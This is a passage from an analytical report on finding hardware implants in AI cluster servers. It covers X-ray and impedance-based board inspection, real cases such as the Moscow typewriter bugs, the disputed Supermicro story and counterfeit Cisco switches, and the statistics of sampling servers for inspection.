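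Ordinary X-rays can't show what a chip's circuits do. *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) describes a form of laminography that can map a chip's wiring, but it uses a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. Levi and Aeppli tested the method by putting a small error into the chip's design file, and the mismatch with the scanned chip was obvious. A cluster operator would rarely have a design file to compare with the scan.

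The method is also very slow. Scanning a square 0.3 millimetres wide took 30 hours at a resolution of 500 nanometres, and scanning a 40-micrometre area took 60 hours at 19 nanometres. At the faster rate, a GPU die of 800 square millimetres would take about 30 years. Levi and Aeppli expected better sources and optics to eventually increase the X-ray intensity by a factor of up to 10,000, which would allow one square centimetre to be scanned at 250 nanometres in under 30 hours.

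X-rays can damage chips too. Asadi describes repeated scans of 12 flash chips of two models, one from Intel and one from Macronix. No bits flipped and the chips still read correctly, but the Intel chips took longer and longer to erase, and some erase operations failed. The Macronix chips hardly changed. These were old designs, so newer memory may be more or less sensitive.

SMT007 Magazine (2025) reports radiation measurements on chip packages with built-in memory in 2D and 3D X-ray machines. The circuit board absorbed a significant share of the radiation, and aluminium filters reduced the dose further. An inspector can therefore fit a filter and place the board so that it shields the memory. The inspector should also read the flash chips before the scan, in case the radiation changes them, and again afterwards.

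### Comparing a board's electrical response

Electrical comparison usually measures the power network, the copper and components that carry power to every chip. The network's impedance, its opposition to alternating current, varies with frequency. An added part contributes capacitance (C) and inductance (L), which can create a new resonance at a frequency of 1/(2π√(LC)) or shift an existing one.

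Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022) calculated these values in *PDNPulse* for the ATtiny85, a small chip like the one in Elkins's firewall attack. With 0.9 nanofarads and 21 nanohenries, it should resonate at about 37 megahertz. When the team connected one to a test board, a dip appeared in the impedance curve at about 30 megahertz.

Their procedure for checking a board is as follows:

1. Disconnect the power and choose several contact points on the power network, away from large capacitors.
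2. Connect probes to a vector network analyzer, an instrument that sends in a signal and measures how much of it comes back or reaches another point. Calibrate it.
3. Sweep the signal from 300 kilohertz to 3 gigahertz and convert the results to impedance. With n contact points, this gives n(n+1)/2 curves.
4. Compare the curves with those of several genuine boards, and flag the board if the difference exceeds their normal variation.

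Zhu and colleagues compare the curves using the Fréchet distance. This is the length of the shortest rope that could join two people the whole way as each walks along one of the curves without turning back. It compares the overall shape of the curves, so a small shift in frequency affects it less than it would a point-by-point comparison. They set the alarm threshold at the average distance between genuine boards plus three standard deviations.

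They tested seven kinds of board:

| Board | Genuine | Altered or different | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom processor board | 4 | The same 4 | Implants switched on and off | No errors |
| Arduino Due | 5 | 5 | Three added circuits | No errors |
| PYNQ-Z1 | 3 | 2 | Recycled main chip | No errors |
| PYNQ-Z2 | 3 | 2 | Recycled main chip | Errors with a single threshold |
| MSI computer motherboard | 4 | 3 | One different transistor | No errors |
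| Intel network adapter | 3 | 3 | Counterfeit board | No errors |
| Arduino Uno | 13 | 26 | Copies from two other vendors | No errors |

These are good results, but the samples are very small. There were no false alarms on four genuine motherboards, but the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 53% at 95% confidence. For the 13 genuine Arduino Unos, the upper limit is 21%. Even a rate of 5% would flag 500 clean servers in the 10,000-server cluster.

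The tests also show what would cause false alarms. The "counterfeit" motherboards were genuine products from a second production line, which used a different transistor. The method detected this change to one small part among hundreds, but it would just as readily flag an approved substitute. On the PYNQ-Z2 boards, two genuine boards whose main chips were made 12 weeks apart differed more from each other than a genuine board did from an altered one.

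Zhu and colleagues recommend including boards from every known batch in the reference. In the Arduino Uno test, four boards per group and three contact points were enough to classify the boards reliably. Collecting enough reference boards would be much harder for an AI server, which has thousands of parts from many batches.

### Why large boards and Hudson's interposer are difficult

Large boards have many capacitors that steady the supply voltage, and these can mask a nearby implant. Zhu and colleagues simulated an ATtiny85 hidden among them. Measuring at a single point away from the chip gave at most 52% accuracy, hardly better than guessing. Measuring at two points on either side of the chip worked better, but accuracy fell to 59% when the points were far apart. Doubling the number of capacitors made detection harder. This masking is likely to be a serious problem in AI servers, because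 their GPUs need especially steady power.

Measuring at more contact points improves accuracy. On the Arduino Due, single points gave accuracies between 62% and 91%, while every tested set of four gave 100%. *ChipletQuake* (2025), a paper on impedance sensors inside chips, explains that choosing the right frequencies also helps. A board's power and ground layers resonate at frequencies that depend on the board's dimensions, and small changes have a larger effect at those frequencies.

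Measurements of the power network may miss an implant that doesn't connect to it. Zhu and colleagues think an implant could plausibly draw power from a data signal, but write that nobody has reported such an attack. To look for an implant like Hudson's, which draws power this way, an inspector could measure the BMC's flash data line directly. Part of a signal sent along that line would reflect wherever the impedance changes, and the inspector could compare the reflections with those from a golden board. This checks only the chosen line, so it is practical only for a few important connections.

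Measuring power use could also help with parts whose internal firmware a programmer can't read, such as those in power supplies. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that records the power a microcontroller uses while it runs a standard task. A model trained only on clean chips then flags chips that behave differently. The paper proposes this as a quick screen before CT or dismantling, which can take days to weeks per device.

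*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) concerns tampering after installation. Changes inside a closed metal case alter how radio waves travel through it, and earlier researchers showed that this could be measured in a running rack server. Such measurements can't expose an implant that was already there when monitoring began.

### Replacing the golden board with a simulation

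In *Parasitic Circus*, Safa, Schaumont and Tajik argue that operators often can't get a golden board, because making one requires finding a trustworthy factory. They propose simulating the board's electrical response from its design files instead. The simulation has to include parasitics, the small unintended resistances and inductances of real components. Even vendors may not know these exactly, but the researchers argue that approximate values are enough.

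They tested this on one board of their own design, with 242 components. They measured it bare, then with two, three, five, seven and nine capacitors, and scored each measurement against a simulation of each version, with lower scores meaning closer matches. For every simulation, the matching version of the board scored lowest. For example, the simulated five-capacitor board scored 21 against the real five-capacitor board and 60 against the one with seven.

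Some margins were very thin. The simulated three-capacitor board scored 30 against the correct board and 33 against the one with a capacitor missing. The method detected the missing capacitor even though it belonged to a neighboring power network, but a slight measurement error could have reversed the result. Scores for correct matches ranged from 21 to 212, so no single threshold would work for every version.

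The experiment shows that a simulation can sometimes replace a golden board. It doesn't give a false alarm rate for a production run, because the researchers measured only one physical board. They tested counterfeit parts only by changing values in the simulation. An operator would still need to measure many clean servers to learn how much they normally differ.

### How realistic are the tests?

Harrison and colleagues also criticize the use of hand-picked test cases to evaluate electrical methods. They knew of no comprehensive study of how much clean boards vary because of manufacturing or their surroundings. Without one, nobody can predict how often a method would flag a clean board. Zhu and colleagues partly address this by simulating manufacturing variation. Their method performed well with component values varying by up to 20%, but they simulated a simple two-layer board, not a server.

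*5G Hardware Supply Chain Security Through Physical Measurements* (Booth, Dowell and colleagues, 2022) describes an independent test of five related systems that were close to commercial release. Each was meant to recognize altered chips from small differences in their physical behavior. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, which ran the test, made a standard encryption chip and five altered versions that it designed to be detectable by these systems. In blind tests, none of the systems detected the alterations at a statistically significant level. Alterations are harder to detect in chips than in boards, and the equipment may have improved since, but the result is a good reason to distrust perfect scores from a developer's own tests.

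Booth and colleagues recommend standard test articles, which are samples with known alterations that different laboratories can measure in the same way. For server boards, a useful set would include clean boards from many batches and boards with implants of several sizes, some next to large capacitors and some without a power connection. Before buying a vendor's equipment, an operator could require the vendor to report detection and false alarm rates on that set.

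## Have such inspections ever found an implant?

Inspectors have found hardware implants, but the best-documented ones were in typewriters. The clearest discovery on servers is iLOBleed, which was altered firmware. No public report seems to describe a malicious part on a server board in enough detail for outsiders to check. The rest of the record is a disputed news story, counterfeits, location trackers, and undocumented parts.

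| Case | Inspector and method | Result | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typewriters at US missions in the Soviet Union, 1984 | US National Security Agency (NSA); X-ray comparison | Malicious implants in 16 machines | Official history |
| Supermicro servers, 2018 news story | Allegedly Amazon, Apple and others; board checks and X-rays | Disputed | Unnamed sources |
| Supermicro boards, 2018 audit | Nardello & Co; examination and functional tests of a sample | Nothing malicious | Letter to customers |
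| Counterfeit Cisco switches, 2020 | F-Secure; board comparison, flash read-out, signal recording | Added circuit that helped the fakes pass as genuine | Full technical report |
| Network power adapter, 2021 | Savannah River National Laboratory; X-ray, traffic analysis, teardown | Normal manufacturing differences | Full report |
| AI servers, 2024–25 | Resellers; search by hand | Location trackers | Unnamed sources; an affidavit about a search |
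| Solar inverters, 2025–26 | US national laboratories; comparison with documentation | Two of about 30 differed, for innocent reasons | Press accounts of an unreleased report |

### Bloomberg's story about Supermicro

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek alleged that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to server boards from Supermicro, an American company that used contractors in China. As Mehta and colleagues summarize it, much of the story described successful inspections. While Amazon was considering buying Elemental Technologies, a video company that used Supermicro servers, outside evaluators allegedly found a chip on the servers that was not in the design. Amazon's security team then allegedly found altered boards in Beijing and X-rayed the chips. Apple allegedly found similar chips in 2015 and replaced 7,000 servers. Bloomberg cited 17 unnamed sources and put the number of affected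 companies at almost 30.

The companies denied it. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, called the story "100 percent a lie". Supermicro (2021) quotes the heads of the Department of Homeland Security and of US national intelligence, who said they had seen no evidence for it, and the NSA, which was "befuddled". According to Business Insider, no other reporters managed to corroborate the story. Bloomberg stood by it and said that its reporters and editors had vetted it thoroughly. In 2021 it published further allegations, and the NSA replied that it could not confirm that the incident had happened.

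Some of these denials are more informative than others. An official who has seen no evidence may not have been told about it. But Apple would know whether it had found implants and removed thousands of servers, so its denial is hard to explain as ignorance.

The article also gave other owners very little to check. FitzPatrick, who built the debug-port implant mentioned earlier, pointed out in Securing Hardware's *Do I Have a Hardware Implant?* that the chip and position shown in the article were only representative, so an owner with a suspect board had no picture of the real part to compare with the board.

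Mehta and colleagues nevertheless tell the story largely as fact. They write that the government had "conclusive evidence" and mention the denials only near the end. They also describe Supermicro's removal from the Nasdaq in August 2018 as a later event, although it happened before the article came out.

Harrison and colleagues are much more cautious. They found too little detail to analyze, because the article's only definite claims were that the implant took control of a processor and that its code involved the BMC. They studied the designs by Hudson and Elkins instead. Harrison and colleagues also list about a dozen papers on tamper detection that cite the story as motivation, so a good deal of research is motivated partly by an attack that outsiders can't examine. Harrison works for Bloomberg L.P., the news organization's parent company, though he and his colleagues don't vouch for the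 story. Tehranipoor is an author of both papers.

### What the Supermicro audit can show

In December 2018, Supermicro told customers that an outside firm it had hired had found no malicious hardware. Its letter (Supermicro, 2018) says the firm examined a "representative sample" that included the type of board in the article, boards bought by companies that the article named, and newer boards. *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards* (Menn, 2018) cites a person familiar with the work, who identified the firm as Nardello & Co. and said it had also examined software and design files and had found no unauthorized parts or signals.

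The letter doesn't name the firm or give the number of boards, and it describes the methods only as a thorough examination and a range of functional tests. Reuters' source said customers could ask for more detail.

If the spies had put a chip on every board of a given model, carefully examining one board would have revealed it. The audit is therefore good evidence against tampering on that scale. It is much weaker evidence against chips on a few boards meant for particular customers, as Engadget noted at the time. The chance of catching those depends on how many boards Nardello examined and where it got them.

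The two accounts differ slightly on the second point. Supermicro referred to boards that the named companies had bought, while Reuters' source referred to versions sold to Apple and Amazon. Boards taken from Apple's or Amazon's own servers would test Bloomberg's claim directly, but boards of the same models from a warehouse would not, because an attacker who picked specific customers would have had no reason to alter them.

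Functional tests and photographs could both miss an interposer like Hudson's, and Supermicro didn't say whether Nardello used X-rays. But the check of the design files covers a case that board comparison misses, where somebody adds a part to the design itself and every board then matches it.

The audit and the denials make it hard to believe that factories put implants on large numbers of boards for almost 30 companies, but the audit does not rule out that someone altered a few.

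### The typewriters in Moscow

The best evidence that inspection can find hardware implants comes from Project GUNMAN. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012) describes the project from the NSA's side. In 1983 the agency learned that an allied country had found a sophisticated Soviet bug in its embassy's equipment. Crypto Museum identifies the ally as France and the equipment as a teleprinter. NSA analysts concluded that the Soviets must have built more of these devices, and that if they had gone this far against a U.S. ally, they were probably targeting the United States too. The analysts also judged that normally only the very best technicians would find anything by taking equipment apart and looking inside.

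In the spring of 1984, the NSA replaced most of the electronic equipment at the US embassy in Moscow and shipped about 11 tons of the old equipment home. About 25 people examined it, looking over and X-raying each item and comparing the images with known standards. This is the golden-board method applied to typewriters and printers instead of server boards. Boing Boing, quoting IEEE Spectrum, reports that they took tens of thousands of X-rays before a technician noticed a small coil of wire inside a typewriter's power switch.

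The National Cryptologic Foundation's *1984* (2024) dates the discovery to 23 July 1984. The search eventually found implants in 16 IBM typewriters from Moscow and Leningrad, where the Soviets had been using such implants since 1976. Each implant sat in a hollow support bracket below the keyboard. According to Crypto Museum, only X-rays revealed the implants, which could not be found with the naked eye or the detection equipment of the period.

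The NSA's analysts often found that equipment diagrams did not match what the manufacturer had delivered, a problem that a server inspector would also face. To avoid the same trouble later, they X-rayed and dismantled every replacement item before sending it to Moscow and recorded any oddities. They also coated components with a material that would show tampering, and sealed the equipment in plastic bags that they believed the Soviets couldn't copy.

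The implants had worked for about eight years in a building whose staff expected the Soviets to spy on them. A tip from outside, not a routine inspection, led to the search.

### The counterfeit Cisco switches

The most detailed public report on tampered network hardware is by Janushkevich (2020), in *The Fake Cisco*. In autumn 2019, a company found that some of its Cisco network switches had stopped working after a software upgrade, and then learned that it had bought counterfeits. It asked F-Secure, a security firm, to find out whether they contained a backdoor. F-Secure had two counterfeits and a genuine switch of the same model, and worked roughly as follows:

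1. The team compared the boards. One counterfeit had a tiny extra circuit board on the underside, with four wires running to a small memory chip. It also had solder residue around its main flash chip, which suggested that somebody had replaced the chip. The other counterfeit had a different part in place of the small memory chip, and somebody had removed the markings with a laser.
2. They copied the main software from the first counterfeit through its own console. Its hash matched Cisco's official release.
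3. They removed the flash chips from all three switches and read them with an external programmer. A comparison with official firmware showed that somebody had changed eight bytes in one of the startup programs and added a larger block of code.
4. The switch should have rejected the altered program, because the signature no longer matched. To find out why it didn't, the team recorded the signals on the wires of the small memory chip.

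The recording showed that a security processor inside the main chip fetched its own firmware twice, once to verify the signature and once to run it. The extra circuit let the first copy through unchanged and altered the second. The altered firmware compared only two bytes of certain signatures, so the switch accepted startup code it should have refused. Bosch and Hudson demonstrated the same kind of attack on a laptop in 2019, and the counterfeiters were using it in products they sold.

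The circuit was meant to get past Cisco's check that the hardware was genuine. Janushkevich concluded with "a reasonable level of confidence" that the switches contained no backdoor, and told Channel Futures that the counterfeiters probably only wanted to make money. The circuit would still have made it easier for an attacker who broke in over the network to install lasting malware.

This circuit is the closest public example of what a server inspector is looking for, since it differs from a spy's implant only in motive. It took several methods to understand. The software copy looked clean. The flash dump contained the altered startup program but didn't show why the switch accepted it. The extra board was visible in the photographs, but they didn't show what it did.

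Comparing the board with a genuine one would have exposed this part quickly, because the counterfeiters had not tried very hard to hide it. But the buyer had not done this, and investigated only because the switches broke. If the counterfeiters' changes had still worked after Cisco's upgrade, the switches might have stayed in service for years.

### The NSA's catalogue

A leaked American document, the ANT catalogue, provides evidence from the attacker's side. Harrison and colleagues review its hardware implants. One attaches to the debug connection of a server board and installs malware on the processor. Others sit in USB cables, network sockets or expansion cards, and some can send data by radio from computers with no network connection. Still others change how they reflect a radar beam, so someone at a distance can read a signal without the implant needing a powerful transmitter.

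Agents installed some of these by interdiction, which means intercepting equipment in transit and altering it. Hobbyists later recreated several of the designs with cheap parts, which supports the claim that they would work.

The catalogue shows that at least one government had server implants ready to use, but not how often anyone installed them, and it isn't the result of an inspection. It is also old, and its expansion-card implant, for example, was for Windows versions no later than Vista. Harrison and colleagues argue that better security design would stop most of the devices, but not those that only transmit sound or a location.

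### Trackers in AI servers

In August 2025, Reuters' *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reported that American authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers because they suspected the buyers would send the servers to China in breach of export controls. The trackers were usually in the packaging. In one 2024 case, according to two people in the supply chain, a shipment of Dell servers with NVIDIA chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers.

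People have opened AI servers and found devices that the manufacturer had not listed. One source had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Supermicro servers. Two resellers in China said they regularly searched for trackers. An affidavit in an American smuggling case quotes a message telling one of the defendants to look carefully for a tracker on servers made by Quanta.

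The trackers aren't implants in the sense used here, because nothing in Reuters' report suggests that they read or change what the server does. Some were also about as large as a smartphone, so finding them is weak evidence that an inspector would spot a part the size of a resistor. The access needed to install them is more worrying, because a spy agency with the same access could add something worse. Reuters' sources didn't know who had installed the trackers or where on the route, and one said that authorities can install them without the company's knowledge.

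### Undocumented radios in solar equipment

In May 2025, a Reuters story carried by TechCentral said that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters, which convert the output of solar panels for the power grid. They had also found hidden cellular radios in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. The two unnamed sources did not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices had been found. In the post *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, the well-known security writer Schneier (2025) called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo".

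Later that year, Slashdot's *US Warns Hidden Radios May Be Embedded In Solar-Powered Highway Infrastructure* quoted another Reuters story, about a Federal Highway Administration advisory. The advisory said that undocumented cellular radios had been found in certain foreign inverters and battery systems. This report made it more likely that the radios existed, but not that anyone had put them there to do harm.

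The US Department of Energy then had its national laboratories examine about 30 inverters and found no definitive evidence of malicious wireless functions. Groom, who saw the January 2026 report for Reuters, wrote that two inverters differed from their documentation and that the department judged both differences unintentional and harmless. The department explained that documentation often covers only the communication features that the manufacturer has switched on, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026).

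This is a plausible explanation for many undocumented parts, and it would apply to servers too. A manufacturer may fit the same radio or controller to every unit and describe it only to customers who pay for the feature. But the department hasn't released its report, and the press accounts don't show whether the 30 inverters included the models behind the 2025 story.

In 2021, a county in Georgia found an unfamiliar adapter at one of its fire stations. A person posing as a county IT worker had installed the adapter, which supplies power through a network cable. The Savannah River National Laboratory compared it with a new adapter of the same model (Tauscher, 2021, *Power Over Ethernet Investigation Report*). X-rays showed small differences in the soldering. Inside, one chip had different markings and a date code two years later. The laboratory attributed the differences to separate production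 runs and recorded no suspicious network traffic.

The investigators had good reason to expect an implant, and their X-rays showed differences, but the adapter seems to have been ordinary. The report doesn't identify the visitor.

### FitzPatrick's advice to owners

After the Bloomberg story, many people asked FitzPatrick to examine their hardware or recommend someone who could. FitzPatrick told most of them not to bother, because they would be unlikely targets even if every claim in the article were true. Without a description of a real implant, an inspector would have to analyze every part on the board, which is slow and destructive and could cost six or seven figures. Most attackers have easier ways in through software and firmware, so the money would be better spent on securing those. Few companies can do the inspection properly, and FitzPatrick warned that others would exploit the scare.

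The procedure FitzPatrick describes explains the price. A server board has at least ten parts with firmware, hundreds of active chips and thousands of passive parts such as resistors. The inspector lists them all and asks the manufacturer about any unexpected wires or modules. The inspector tests each extra part electrically while the server runs, then removes it, copies any firmware, and opens the package to look inside. The inspector then X-rays the whole board and finally repeats the same analysis on every other part, down to the resistors. FitzPatrick considers this last step essential, though an inspector may be able to do it in batches.

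Even an extra part with no innocent explanation may only be evidence of fraud. FitzPatrick wrote that practically every published picture of a hardware implant shows a device for passing off counterfeit hardware as genuine, much like the one in the Cisco switches.

FitzPatrick's advice is more credible because someone who teaches hardware testing for a living might be expected to encourage such work. But the advice makes an exception for operators of critical systems who already have a well-funded security program, and the operator of a large AI cluster could well qualify. Such an operator can also afford to destroy a few boards out of 10,000 and press the manufacturer for documentation that a small customer would never get. FitzPatrick's cheaper suggestions, which make sense for any owner, are to ask vendors how they protect their supply chain and to set security requirements before buying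 the next generation of hardware.

### Are implants rare, or do people rarely find them?

Inspections may have found so little because there is little to find. FitzPatrick, who has spent years in the field, wrote that people regularly find card skimmers and devices that record keystrokes, but that nobody had seen a hardware backdoor deployed in a server. An attacker who can rewrite a BMC's firmware over the network has little reason to risk soldering a chip onto a board, where it could become physical evidence. The Bloomberg story also gave many Supermicro customers a reason to look, and the first to publish evidence of a real implant would have become famous.

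The other explanation is that few people look hard enough, and those who find something keep quiet. For example, the public learned of the Moscow typewriters in March 1985, eight months after the discovery, because somebody told CBS News, and the NSA's history of the case dates from 2012. The resellers who removed trackers from AI servers had a reason not to publish, since they were breaking export controls. A company that found an implant might fear for its reputation, and an intelligence agency might prefer to watch the implant and learn who was using it.

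Organizations keep many of the negative results private too. Supermicro published a letter instead of Nardello's report, the Department of Energy shared its findings with only some of the industry, and Apple has not said what its staff found when they photographed server boards. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how many boards inspectors have examined for each implant they found. The inspections described here with usable numbers cover a few dozen devices, mostly inverters. If one server in a thousand carried an implant, inspections on that scale would probably find none.

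The lack of a published example is strong evidence against an extra chip on every board of a popular model, because those boards would sit in thousands of buildings, where any curious engineer might find one. It is weaker evidence against tampering with a few servers on their way to one important customer, which would leave almost no public trace. The ANT catalogue and the trackers show that governments can and do tamper with shipments in this way. Such attacks have very probably happened to servers, but there is too little public information to usefully estimate how often.

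The average server owner's risk is also a poor guide to the risk for a large AI cluster. The cluster's model weights (the files that contain a trained model) could be worth billions of dollars to a rival state, so as a target it is closer to the Moscow embassy than to an ordinary office server room. The NSA decided to search its own equipment without proof that it contained bugs, because it knew that a capable opponent had built such a device and used it on a less important target.

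## How many servers must be inspected?

The NSA could search everything it shipped home from Moscow, but an operator with 10,000 servers will usually want to inspect a random sample and draw a conclusion about the rest. The sample size needed depends mainly on how many servers the attacker altered, which the operator doesn't know.

### The chance that a sample includes an implant

Let N be the number of servers in the cluster, K the number that carry an implant, and n the number that the inspector picks at random. Assume for now that the inspector recognizes every implant. The chance of finding at least one is:

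1 − C(N−K, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If K of the N servers contain implants and the inspector samples n, there are C(N, n) possible samples, and C(N−K, n) of them contain only clean servers. A random draw makes every sample equally likely, so the chance of missing all the implants is C(N−K, n)/C(N, n). With 10 servers, two of them implanted, and a sample of three, 56 of the 120 possible samples are clean, so the inspector has a 53% chance of finding at least one implant.

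For the 10,000-server cluster, the formula gives these results:

| Servers with implants | Sample needed for a 95% chance | Chance with a sample of 294 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 294 | 95% |
| 10 | 2,590 | 26% |
| 5 | 4,510 | 14% |
| 2 | 7,760 | 6% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 3% |

Sampling therefore works well when a large share of the servers in a delivery carry the implant, but fails when only a few chosen servers do. *TPAD* (2015), a paper on malicious circuits in chips, reaches the same conclusion about tests that destroy the chip.

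The number of servers to inspect hardly depends on the size of the cluster if the share of altered servers stays the same. IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), an international standard for finding pests in plant shipments, uses the same formula. Its tables give a sample of 258 for a shipment of 1,000 units with 1% infested, 294 for 10,000 units and 298 for 100,000. But an attacker who wants a foothold may need to alter only the same small number of servers in a cluster of any size. Large clusters are then harder to protect by inspecting a sample, because finding at least one of 10 implants takes 258 inspections among 1,000 servers and about 2,590 among 10,000.

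### What a clean sample proves

Manufacturers call this method acceptance sampling. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, the American military used it on bullets in the Second World War because testing every bullet would have left none to ship. The most thorough board inspections have the same problem because they destroy the board.

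NIST stresses that sampling is meant to decide whether to accept a batch, not to estimate its quality. If 294 sampled servers turn out clean, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 100 of the 10,000 carry an implant that the inspection would have recognized. There could still be one such server, or 50. Supermicro never said how many boards Nardello examined, so outsiders can't calculate a similar limit for that audit.

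Factories often accept a batch with a few defects in the sample. For implants the acceptable number is zero, as it is in many countries for the most serious plant pests. The IPPC warns that a shipment can still contain pests even if none are found in the sample.

### When inspectors miss implants

Real inspections have a detection rate, d, below 100%. An implanted server has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, and the inspector then flags it with probability d, so the chance of catching that particular server is d·n/N. The chance of catching at least one of K is roughly:

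1 − (1 − d·n/N)^K

If 100 servers carry implants and inspection detects half of the implants in the servers examined, the sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one rises from 294 to about 590. With 10 implants, it rises from 2,590 to about 5,180. With one implant and a detection rate of 80%, inspecting all 10,000 servers gives only an 80% chance of finding it.

*Lot-by-Lot Acceptance Sampling for Attributes*, a chapter of the textbook *Statistical Quality Control*, leaves inspection error to an online supplement. That may be reasonable for ordinary defects, but attackers design implants to escape notice, so d could easily matter more than the sample size.

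The formula also assumes that misses are independent. This is realistic when they result from fatigue or a blurred photograph, but not when the method can't detect the implant. A flash dump would miss Hudson's interposer on the hundredth server for the same reason as on the first. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 50% chance that its method can detect a certain implant. If 100 servers carry that implant, a sample of 590 gives about a 50% chance of finding it, not 95%. A larger sample doesn't help, so the operator needs a second method. Hiding dummy implants in routine inspections, as suggested earlier for boards, would show which kinds the inspectors can find.

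When implants are few, the chance of finding one depends on the check's detection rate, d, multiplied by the number of servers inspected, n. A weak check on every server can therefore be more likely to find one than a strong check on a sample. If one server in 10,000 has an implant, a quick check that catches 30% of implants has a 30% chance of finding it when used on every server. A scan that catches 95% of implants has only a 3% chance if it is used on 294 servers.

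Nuclear inspectors are similarly unsure what they are looking for, so the International Atomic Energy Agency calculates its chance of finding at least one defective item for a range of ways to divert nuclear material (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021, *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations For IAEA Safeguards*). A cluster operator should likewise try several values of K and d, including those that most favor the attacker, before choosing a sample size.

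### False alarms

At the 1% false alarm rate used earlier for firmware comparison, inspecting the whole cluster would lead to about 100 investigations of clean servers, while inspecting a sample of 294 would lead to about three. In the example with 100 implants and a 50% detection rate, inspecting a sample of 590 would raise about nine alarms, three of them real.

Three investigations are manageable, but the operator can't reject a delivery every time there is an alarm. With a 1% false alarm rate, a sample of 294 servers from a clean cluster has a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Statisticians call the chance of rejecting a good batch the producer's risk, and NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* gives typical values of 1% to 20%. Keeping this risk at 5% with the same sample would require a false alarm rate of about one in 5,700, far better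 than anything in the published tests of board inspection.

The operator should therefore examine each server that triggers an alarm by another method before deciding about the delivery. It shouldn't draw a new sample in the hope of a better answer. IPPC calls resampling unacceptable unless there is a technical reason, such as a mistake in the original sampling.

If inspectors confirm one implant in a sample of 294, there may well be dozens more in the cluster, so the operator has to inspect everything that came from the same source. Factories commonly inspect every unit in a rejected batch and replace the defective ones, according to NIST.

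### Why proposals for AI chips need so few inspections

Several researchers have applied sampling to AI chips, mostly to enforce export controls or treaties. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training, and that inspectors check random chips for signs of a forbidden training run or of tampering. Shavit's equation has the same structure as the one above, except that K/N is the share of chips that the run needs and d is the chance that a chip in the run has recorded a fingerprint by the time of inspection. With one fingerprint every 10 days on average and a 30-day inspection period, that chance is 95%.

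For an owner with 100,000 chips, Shavit calculated how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end:

| Chips needed to finish the run in a year | Inspections a year |
|---|---|
| 4,030 | 60 |
| 82 | 2,980 |
| 10 | 24,300 |

Estimates of the number of inspections needed to detect chip smuggling are also low. ChinaTalk's *how to enforce the chip ban* suggests that 5,000 inspections a year could give more than 90% confidence that nobody was smuggling enough chips for a supercomputer. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* estimates that 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if inspectors visit larger sites more often. Each of these inspections is a visit to a site that may hold thousands of chips. An inspector can see that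 a hall is half empty without opening any servers, but finding an implant on a server's board requires opening that server.

The proposals by Shavit and ChinaTalk depend on the violator needing many chips, as a large training run does. But an implant in one server could be enough to steal a model if that server holds a copy of the weights. The low figures therefore apply to implants only if an attacker has spread them widely. The extreme case is a backdoor in a chip's design, which every copy of the chip contains. To detect one, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes comparing a few randomly selected chips with the intended design.

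Random checks may also deter attackers. Shavit assumes an opponent who breaks the rules only if it can still appear to comply. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which concerns checks on AI fine-tuning rather than hardware, argues that a provider can't know which items a customer will check, and that one detection would permanently destroy trust in the provider. A 26% chance of exposure might well deter a board manufacturer with 10 altered servers in the cluster, but a spy agency that expects nobody to trace the implant has much less to lose.

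### Sampling each batch

If the 10,000 servers arrived in 20 batches of 500, a random sample of 294 would average about 15 from each batch, but some batches could by chance have far fewer. IPPC recommends drawing a separate sample from each group where possible, which it says almost always improves detection.

If an attacker altered every server in one batch, inspecting one server from each batch, or 20 in total, would find the implant. If each inspection had only a 50% chance of detecting the implant and misses were independent, inspecting five servers from each batch, or 100 in total, would give a 97% chance of finding it. But if the attacker altered only five servers in a batch, the operator would need to inspect 225 from each batch, or 4,500 in total, for a 95% chance.

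Inspecting a fixed percentage of servers is a poor rule because the same percentage is less likely to find an implant in a smaller group. If an implant affects 1% of the servers, inspecting 2% of the whole cluster has an 87% chance of finding it. Inspecting 2% of a single batch of 500 means checking 10 servers, which has about a 10% chance.

The groups should match the points where an attacker could have acted: the factory and production week for tampering during assembly, the shipment for interdiction, and the seller for counterfeits. A server can belong to several groups because its main board and GPU tray may come from different factories.

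### Servers with the most access

A random sample gives every server the same chance of being inspected, but an attacker may prefer servers that hold encryption keys, store complete model weights or manage other machines. If 200 of a cluster's 10,000 servers fit this description, the operator could inspect them all and then take a random sample of 294 from the other 9,800. With a detection rate of 80%, inspecting all 200 would give an 80% chance of catching a single implant among them, compared with about 2% from a random sample of 294 from the whole cluster. Sampling the other 9,800 is still necessary because the results for the 200 can't be generalized to them.

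The operator can also assign these roles at random after delivery. An attacker at the factory then can't know which servers will hold the keys, and an altered server has a 2% chance of becoming one of the 200. Random assignment helps less if an implant can spread from an ordinary server over the management network.

### Keeping the selection secret

A supplier who knows which servers the operator will inspect can make sure those are clean. The operator should therefore choose the servers after delivery, using a random number generator on a computer outside the cluster. If inspectors instead pick whatever is easiest to reach, or walk down the aisle and point, an attacker could guess that they prefer the first rack delivered or servers at waist height.

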